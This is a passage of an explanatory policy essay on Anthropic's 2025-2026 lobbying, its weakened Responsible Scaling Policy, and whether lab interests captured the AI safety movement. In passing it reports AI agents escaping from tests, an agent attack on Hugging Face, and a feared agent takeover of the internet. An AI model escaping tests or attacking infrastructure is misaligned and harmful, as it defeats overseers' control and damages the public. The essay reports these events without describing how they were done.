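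The choice therefore depends on a political forecast, which changed during 2026. Amodei told Calvin that when he asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, the idea was at or beyond the edge of what politicians would consider, but said opinion had since moved. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act dates from July, before most of the public alarm over AI agents escaping from tests and researchers resigning in protest, and concludes that a bill drafted for the autumn should have been stronger.

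State legislation gives some support to the argument for modest laws. California passed SB 53 without requiring outside audits, and Illinois required them the next year. But New York's governor used SB 53 as the model for weakening the more ambitious RAISE Act.

SB 1047 may well have done more to bring about SB 53, a more modest law, than an equally modest bill would have done in 2024. It passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it, and he then commissioned the report on which Senator Wiener based much of SB 53. Its defeat therefore doesn't prove that strict bills achieve nothing.

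Later state laws can build on a modest one only if Congress lets states pass them, so Anthropic's reasoning justifies its support for SB 53 much better than it justifies the leaked draft.

By the end of November Amodei had largely accepted this point. In his second essay, he wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted to preserve existing liability law, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit just by complying with the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions, which are much closer than the draft was to what Encode had asked for. However, "most areas" leaves Anthropic room to ask for some preemption.

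### What version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped

Anthropic's own safety framework is the best evidence of how competition affects its commitments. The original Responsible Scaling Policy promised a pause if safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the new version, calls promises of this kind "if-then" commitments. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* repeated the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

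Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with rules for external review. Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

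GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main reason for compromise is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without removing most of the risk. If five equally dangerous companies are racing and one stops, at least four-fifths of the risk remains, and more if its customers and researchers move to the other four.

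Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalled that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

Some of them got that impression from Anthropic's staff. One critic recalled in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. He said they had called it an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company to it. This is compatible with Karnofsky's account, because the written policy could allow for changes while employees encouraged outsiders to rely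 on it.

The collective action argument is sound if competitors won't follow, but it raises a problem for the race to the top. If competitors had followed Anthropic's example and made equally firm promises to pause, Anthropic would have had little reason to fear falling behind. After more than two years, they evidently had not. Competitors may be much more willing to copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework, than a promise to stop.

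Anthropic itself says that competition changed the policy. It is harder to tell whether executives were thinking of revenue or of their influence on safety, because falling behind would threaten both. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition makes all laboratories spend too little on safety because they can't risk falling behind. He also thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

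Anthropic has still slowed down voluntarily since then. It moved the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to help build later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly shows how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if its competitors had to do the same.

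### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's argument changed in September, when he no longer claimed that a good example and investment in safety were enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that, since about that summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

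He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether a developer was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others need competitors and governments to cooperate.

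Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too primitive for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a substantial concession to those who had asked for a pause, though he believes they asked too early.

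In the essay, Amodei also says that the race to the top has limits. He thinks Anthropic can get competitors to copy a practice such as admitting evaluators, but can't slow them down by slowing down itself. More than 1,200 employees of the laboratories agree. They signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for controlling the pace of all frontier AI development, but did not ask it to change the pace yet.

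Sacks gave the opposite answer. He supported slower development but said that companies could just agree not to build superintelligence. He argued that asking for their preferred regulations first would "look like blackmail" (The Straits Times, *To slow down or not?*). Amodei replies that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. That is an obstacle to an agreement, but it doesn't prevent a company from acting alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety.

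Anthropic's lobbying that month did not match the essay. While Amodei was asking democratic governments to help control the pace of AI, his company was showing lawmakers a draft under which the government would have struggled to stop a model. His November essay brought the two closer together. It proposed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments that cover internal training and use as well as release
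- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- the waiting period before a new model helps to build later ones
- a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

The last of these would let the government act if safeguards were inadequate, whereas the leaked draft required a catastrophe to be imminent. Mowshowitz welcomed much of the plan but worried that companies could satisfy the rules on testing and risk reports without taking them seriously.

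Amodei still rejects a complete pause. He thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would recognise that it had reached that point. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country and company joined, which would remove only the first objection.

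### Leaving, staying and the effect on the race

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told researchers who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. In his open letter of 8 October, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's argument that it must get there before the others. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

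Bengio acknowledged that there are real reasons to stay, especially employees' access to information and resources. He also has an interest in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it needed people like them. But he reached his view after a long career in which, by his own account, he believed what let him continue the work he loved. He repeated the advice after Anthropic's stock market debut, telling CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

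An employee who resigns loses influence inside the company but may gain it outside. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a widely shared post on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon prompted the essay, but his resignation increased the public pressure. Benton took a middle course by joining the evaluator METR. Amodei named METR as the sort of organisation that could supply embedded evaluators, so someone in Benton's position might continue to examine a laboratory's work without being employed by it.

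Some critics go further than Bengio, whose advice is for individuals, and argue that the world would be safer if Anthropic did not exist. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but thinks their sincerity makes AI development look respectable. In a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he said, "If they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." Some effective altruists add that several of Anthropic's founders worked directly on scaling up OpenAI's early language models, and that their safety research has produced nothing that justifies the resulting speed-up in AI development.

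Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, but he claims that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration. Neither he nor his critics can test this claim directly, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Other companies would surely have continued to build better models, which weakens the criticism, but they might have had less competition and investment.

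Several safety advocates accept the defence only in part. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in a debate with Shapira that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but needed a different approach to government. He still thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be better than the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

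In his view, how far to accept the defence depends on how hard it is to make very powerful AI safe. If careful work like Anthropic's can solve the problem, having a careful company at the frontier is valuable, and its mistakes over legislation are worth correcting without giving up on the company. If the problem is much harder, Anthropic's care will not protect anyone, and a law that can stop every developer, including Anthropic, matters far more than the company's good example.

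## The charge that laboratory interests captured the movement

Critics have accused Anthropic of two opposite kinds of capture. David Sacks, the White House adviser, says the company spreads fear of AI to get regulation that suits it. Some people in the safety movement say Anthropic used the movement's trust to escape regulation that would have constrained it. Sacks's version fits rather poorly with the laws that passed. The critics within the movement have good evidence that Anthropic changed course after the movement helped build it, but much weaker evidence that advocates softened their demands for its sake.

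### What capture means

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, argues that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit it. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each firm it protects while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby and the customers hardly notice. One of Stigler's examples was American states' weight limits on trucks, which protected railways from competition.

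Later scholars complained that people had begun to see capture in any rule a company liked. Sprinkler makers benefit from fire codes, but the codes also save lives. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused that shift.

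In the same book, the law professor James Kwak described a subtler process he called cultural capture. Even without offers of money or jobs, regulators may adopt an industry's worldview because they admire the people in it, mix with them socially or see them as members of their own group.

The idea of movement capture draws more on Kwak's account of cultural capture than on Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. Many effective altruists and Anthropic employees share friends, former employers and a vocabulary, so cultural capture is plausible. But people with this much in common would also agree about many things for honest reasons. The table lists the main explanations for agreement between the advocates and the company.

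| Explanation | What happened, if it is right | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Anthropic obtained rules that serve it at the public's expense | Rules that burden its competitors more than itself |
| Movement capture | Advocates came to serve Anthropic's interests | Softer demands and less criticism wherever Anthropic has something to lose |
| Shared belief | Both sides learned the same ideas from the same movement | Agreement even among people with no financial tie to the company |
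| Coalition bargaining | Advocates gave up some demands to win support or votes | Weaker bills, with the old demands returning when politics allows |
| Simple error | Advocates misjudged the company or a bill | Changes of mind when better evidence arrives |

Several of these can be true at once. An advocate may honestly agree with Anthropic about most things, drop a demand to get its support, and still find it harder to criticise a friend than a stranger.

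### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

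Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains his theory that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which then eliminate competition from startups and open-source developers. The DMV issues driving licences in many American states.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought modest rules now might prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power.

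A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) began *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* by strongly agreeing with Vice President JD Vance about using AI for medical breakthroughs. This may have been good politics, but it is a poor answer to a charge of capture, since a company that wanted to capture the government would also praise it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the LinkedIn co-founder had defended Anthropic too.

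Part of the argument was about whether Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Albergotti, who has spent years judging what companies say about themselves, concluded that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". That is probably right, but sincere people can still help a commercial interest. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold more on those days. In Anthropic's case, the same people could have both moral and commercial motives.

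The effects of the rules are a better test. The main duties in SB 53 fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Google and Meta are much richer than Anthropic and could comply at least as easily, while a startup below the threshold escapes most of the costs that Anthropic bears. The law therefore doesn't give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors, which is what Sacks's theory most depends on.

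Sacks would have a somewhat better case against the framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026. A newcomer would have to start paying for outside evaluators and stronger security just as it grew large enough to compete. A power to block dangerous models might also be hardest on developers who publish their weights, because they can't recall a model after release. But it could also block Anthropic's own models.

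His claim about the states is weaker still. Advocacy groups, not Anthropic, sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow the bill. Anthropic also criticised the first version of New York's RAISE Act. A company orchestrating a regulatory frenzy would have had little reason to do either.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether both sides were being hypocritical. Sacks and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology interests, but Anthropic expressed "appropriate fear" while spending billions on advancing AI. Both charges may be fair, but they don't show whom a particular law benefits.

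### The fellows in Washington

Two years earlier, in October 2023, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that these fellows drew attention away from AI's present harms, and that the licensing rules popular in their circle would favour leading companies with ties to the same funders. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news feature on the same network, described a "small army" of effective altruists who dominated how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI.

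The suspicion was reasonable in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive was asking Congress for a licensing system. Paying for a fellow in a senator's office also gives a funder access that most advocacy groups can't afford. But critics would still have to show that the fellows used that access to help the laboratories.

In 2024 a group that had grown with grants from Open Philanthropy helped to write SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, because laboratories that controlled this network would hardly have had to spend the summer lobbying against its bill.

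### The charge from inside the movement

The insiders allege that the movement gave Anthropic staff, money and a good reputation, that Anthropic then stopped behaving as its supporters had expected, and that those supporters kept quieter about this than they would have about another company.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how laboratory interests could capture the movement without anyone planning it. ("Moloch" is effective altruist slang for bad results that competition produces although nobody wants them.) Effective altruism made AI safety a top cause, which led its members to take jobs at AI companies. Some of these companies became enormously valuable and made those employees rich. They now give money to effective altruist organisations, including some that evaluate and oversee the companies.

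Each link in that chain is plausible, but the timing limits what it can explain. Most of the staff money can't reach charities before spring 2027, so it can't have bought silence about SB 1047 in 2024. Hopes of future donations and earlier gifts from Anthropic's investors might have had some effect before then.

Two long critiques from 2025 make the charge in more detail. One, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. Its writer describes it as the case against Anthropic rather than a balanced assessment.

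The essay begins at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. It relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 of the chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Most of Anthropic's seven founders also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. The writer argues that this work showed competitors which direction to take.

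The essay's claims up to this point are well supported. The writer then infers that without these people, something like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. The writer notes that Google's executives declined to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT frightened them. That suggests some delay, but the number of years is a guess. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has defended early scaling, arguing that slower progress would have let unused hardware accumulate and made a later jump more sudden. The writer replies that heavy use of chips encourages manufacturers to make more of them.

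The essay also describes how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with founders who talked about safety, recruited people who cared about it and raised early money from the same community. Each then came to depend on a technology giant for computing power. When the community lost faith in one company, it supported the next. This looks more like repeated error than capture, because a captured community would have stayed loyal.

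### What the November 2025 post can support

In the other critique, published in November 2025 and addressed mainly to Anthropic's employees, the writer calls the company untrustworthy. He combines published documents, public statements, and private information from people he does not name with his own conclusions about motives. The table separates these four kinds of material.

| Claim | Kind of support | Main weakness |
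|---|---|---|
| Anthropic quietly dropped commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy | Published versions of the policy | The texts do not reveal the motive |
| Severance agreements stopped some departing staff from criticising Anthropic or mentioning the ban | A co-founder's public reply and former employees' statements | Nobody has published how many people signed |
| Leaders led early backers to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities | Public recollections, plus unnamed sources on one investor | No written promise has appeared |
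| Anthropic opposed compulsory safety frameworks in private meetings in Europe | Unnamed policymakers and nonprofit staff | Outsiders cannot check what was said |
| Anthropic planned to join other companies in weakening or killing the EU's code of practice for advanced AI | Unnamed sources, who say that someone raised this worry with board members | A worry about a plan does not prove that the plan existed |
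| Clark pressed Representative Jay Obernolte to override state AI laws in December 2024 | Unnamed sources | Obernolte may already have wanted to |
| Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 made some effective altruist groups less willing to spend money supporting it | No named group or document | They may simply have thought the bill would fail |
| Anthropic's leaders care more about winning the race than about safety | Inference from all of the above | A change of mind could produce much of the same conduct |

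The claim about spending on SB 1047 matters most to the charge of capture, because it is the only one in the table about advocates holding back on a particular bill. It is also among the hardest to check. A group could resolve the question by publishing what it had planned to spend and why it changed its mind.

The severance agreements are the best-documented way Anthropic discouraged criticism. Some barred departing employees from disparaging the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to. The practice became public in July 2024, two months after a similar scandal at OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce old ones. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that his agreement had been explicit on this point.

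These agreements bound former employees, who knew the most about Anthropic and might have been its best critics, so their silence before July 2024 is weak evidence that they were satisfied. But advocacy groups that had never worked for Anthropic remained free to speak.

There is also a small first-hand example of cultural capture. One member of the community recalled asking several Anthropic employees at a party about the early investor Dustin Moskovitz's belief that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. They said this had been an approximate strategy and never an explicit commitment. The group agreed that this was odd, and the conversation moved on. The community member later regretted letting the subject drop. One conversation proves little about a movement, but this is what cultural capture would look like to someone inside it.

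Anthropic's own statements make the misunderstanding plausible. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that the model pushed the boundaries of AI. Supporters could fairly complain that Anthropic had not announced a change of policy, whether or not it had ever made a promise.

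The post is less reliable on SB 1047. Anthropic's July 2024 letter accepted a compulsory safety protocol and some enforcement before harm occurred, but the post's writer says that the company opposed the protocol requirement and any enforcement before harm. This is a significant overstatement on a point that readers can easily check, which is a reason to be more careful with claims in the post that are harder to verify.

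The post also omits Anthropic's July 2025 announcement that it intended to sign the EU's finished code of practice. Anthropic may still have tried to weaken an earlier draft, since companies often sign what they failed to stop, but the announcement makes the allegation that it wanted to kill the code harder to accept without documents.

### How other people in the movement replied

People who knew the company well wrote hundreds of words in reply to the post. They agreed that the documented facts mattered but disagreed about almost everything else.

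One commenter, a researcher who disclosed large holdings of OpenAI shares, thought readers should treat the post as a useful collection of links and ignore most of its narrative. He found "untrustworthy" too vague and asked whether Anthropic was worse than other laboratories, other companies or people in general, and how the writer distinguished deception from a change of mind. Others replied that this missed the point because, whatever anyone intended, Anthropic had made specific statements and then acted differently.

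An Anthropic employee working on alignment said he had private information pointing to very different conclusions. He rejected the claims that the company had tried to kill SB 1047 and that only internal pressure had improved its behaviour. He thought Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. He had also written down what would make him resign in protest. Because he couldn't share the private information, readers had to decide how far to trust him, which was itself in dispute.

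Another safety researcher thought that many employees trusted Anthropic's leaders too much, and that the leaders had been either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own behaviour when they said they would not push the frontier. But he thought pushing it had probably been good for the world. His position shows that someone can believe most of the factual charges against the company and still support it without having been captured by it.

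Much of the remaining disagreement was about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the danger is fairly small, a careful company that makes good products and does useful safety research looks like a success, and some broken promises are forgivable. If the danger is very large, making AI more capable is a serious harm that good research can't offset. Two people could therefore accept every fact in the same post and still disagree about whether the movement had been right to help Anthropic.

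Another commenter found it implausible that the leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff, since the company is full of people who had left OpenAI over similar concerns. He thought it more likely that the leaders had drifted. People under competitive pressure can make a series of small compromises and sincerely believe in each one. To outsiders, the company would act much like one that had never meant its promises, at least until the leaders faced a decision they could not justify to themselves.

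### Whether advocates softened when Anthropic did

If Anthropic had captured the movement, we would expect advocates to have softened their position when the company softened its own, avoided criticising it by name, and dropped proposals that would cost it money or limit its freedom. We would also expect the groups with the closest ties to Anthropic to have done this most.

The best natural test of this charge came between June and October 2026, when Anthropic moved from its June framework to a weaker draft bill that would have made it harder to stop a model. Nothing in between had made AI look safer, and the attack on Hugging Face had made it look more dangerous. If laboratory interests had captured the movement, it would have found reasons to accept the draft bill.

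Instead, advocates attacked it within days. Nathan Calvin's group has taken money from Jaan Tallinn's fund, and Shakeel Hashim's publication depends on Coefficient Giving. Despite these ties to Anthropic's early backers, both men criticised Anthropic severely and by name.

Mowshowitz used the movement's ties with the company to put pressure on it. He published his first criticism before he had time to read the whole bill, partly so that Anthropic employees could look into it and ask questions. A few days later, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* rejected the company's explanation and described the situation as "quite bad". The critics have readers inside Anthropic, which needs to keep its staff, although people usually discuss these ties as a way for the company to influence its critics.

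Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 2025, while Anthropic was asking only for disclosure, the Center for AI Policy proposed licences for frontier models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 inadequate as a national standard. Safety advocates had also criticised the first Responsible Scaling Policy soon after it came out in 2023. Some thought the name misleading because it assumed companies could scale up their models responsibly.

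On two important questions Anthropic moved towards the advocates, who did not follow the company as a captured movement would have. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing, but Anthropic left outside checks out of its 2025 proposal. Some advocates kept asking for them, and in June 2026 the company called for them again. In October its critics defended stricter state laws against the draft bill, and in November Amodei accepted that federal law should be mainly a floor. This doesn't prove that the advocates persuaded him, because more capable models and the summer's incidents probably helped to change minds on both sides.

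This evidence is biased because people who stay silent leave no record. The articles of October 2026 show that several prominent advocates were willing to criticise Anthropic, but not how many others decided against it, either then or in 2023, when the company was smaller, more trusted and closer to its early supporters.

Capture could also work by selection, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five advocacy groups accept continued AI development under strict rules and five others want to stop it. If donors double the budgets of the first five and give nothing to the others, legislators will mostly hear from groups that tolerate Anthropic's existence. PauseAI's American branch has complained of this kind of selection in its funding. Testing that complaint would require comparing the applications that funders accepted with those they rejected, and funders rarely publish the rejected ones.

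### The narrower demands after the 2024 veto

The strongest evidence for capture is that the sponsors of SB 1047 asked for less in their next California bill, SB 53, and dropped the state power that Anthropic had opposed most.

The sponsors had an obvious political reason to narrow their bill. It needed the signature of the governor who had just vetoed the stronger one, and they could draw on ideas from his own expert report, which he would find hard to reject. Advocates with no interest in Anthropic's welfare would probably have narrowed the bill too.

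New York is a useful comparison because its governor had not vetoed such a bill. In 2025 the RAISE Act still included a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Encode, which sponsored the narrower bill in California, also campaigned for New York's law. If loyalty to Anthropic had caused the retreat in California, we might expect Encode not to have supported a bill that Clark publicly criticised. California's veto better explains the difference between the two states, although the comparison is imperfect because New York's bill had a different author.

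The sponsors also returned to their earlier demands, as would be expected if they had been bargaining. After California removed the outside audit requirement from SB 53, Encode campaigned for the Illinois law that requires such audits every year.

Anthropic may still have influenced these bills by setting the limit of what seemed reasonable. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* places the company to the right of the safety groups and to the left of the rest of the industry. When Anthropic supports a bill, legislators can tell opponents that at least one major developer could accept it. But legislators who see Anthropic object to a provision may assume the provision is extreme, and advocates may then drop it to save the bill. Anthropic would get its way even if the advocates had no loyalty to the company, and a larger donation from someone else would not have helped them.

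The narrowing of SB 53 should do little to change anyone's mind about whether Anthropic had captured the bill's sponsors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it had. The reader also thinks there was a 90% chance that the sponsors would ask for less after the veto if they had been captured, and a 75% chance even if they had not, because of the veto. Seeing them ask for less should then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 23%.

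If captured advocates had a 20% chance of publicly attacking Anthropic's draft, and independent ones a 60% chance, the attacks would lower the probability of capture from 23% to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who suspected that the advocates were protecting their reputations for independence would choose others. But evidence counts for more when capture and independence predict different things, and they predict nearly the same thing about the veto.

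### Evidence that could separate capture from agreement

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence for telling capture from sincere agreement. If an advocacy group decided against a licensing law before it knew Anthropic's view, and wrote down its reasons, sincere agreement would be more likely. Capture would be more likely if the group supported licensing until it got a call from Anthropic or a shared donor, then dropped it without a new argument. Emails about the groups that allegedly held back over SB 1047 could quickly settle that allegation.

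Researchers could also compare how the same groups responded to similar conduct by different companies. They might collect the groups' statements about incidents, weakened safety frameworks and lobbying at Anthropic and OpenAI, remove the companies' names, and ask readers to rate how harsh each statement was and how serious the conduct was. If the groups were consistently gentler with Anthropic over equally serious conduct, that would support the charge but not prove it, because Anthropic's better record in other respects might justify some patience.

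Donations from Anthropic's staff will soon make a cleaner comparison possible. Before most of the money arrives, each advocacy group could publish its position on blocking authority, outside evaluation and preemption. Researchers could later compare the groups that received Anthropic money with similar groups that asked for it and were narrowly turned down. If only the recipients softened their positions, and they gave no new reasons for doing so, that would be the kind of evidence of capture that has been missing so far.
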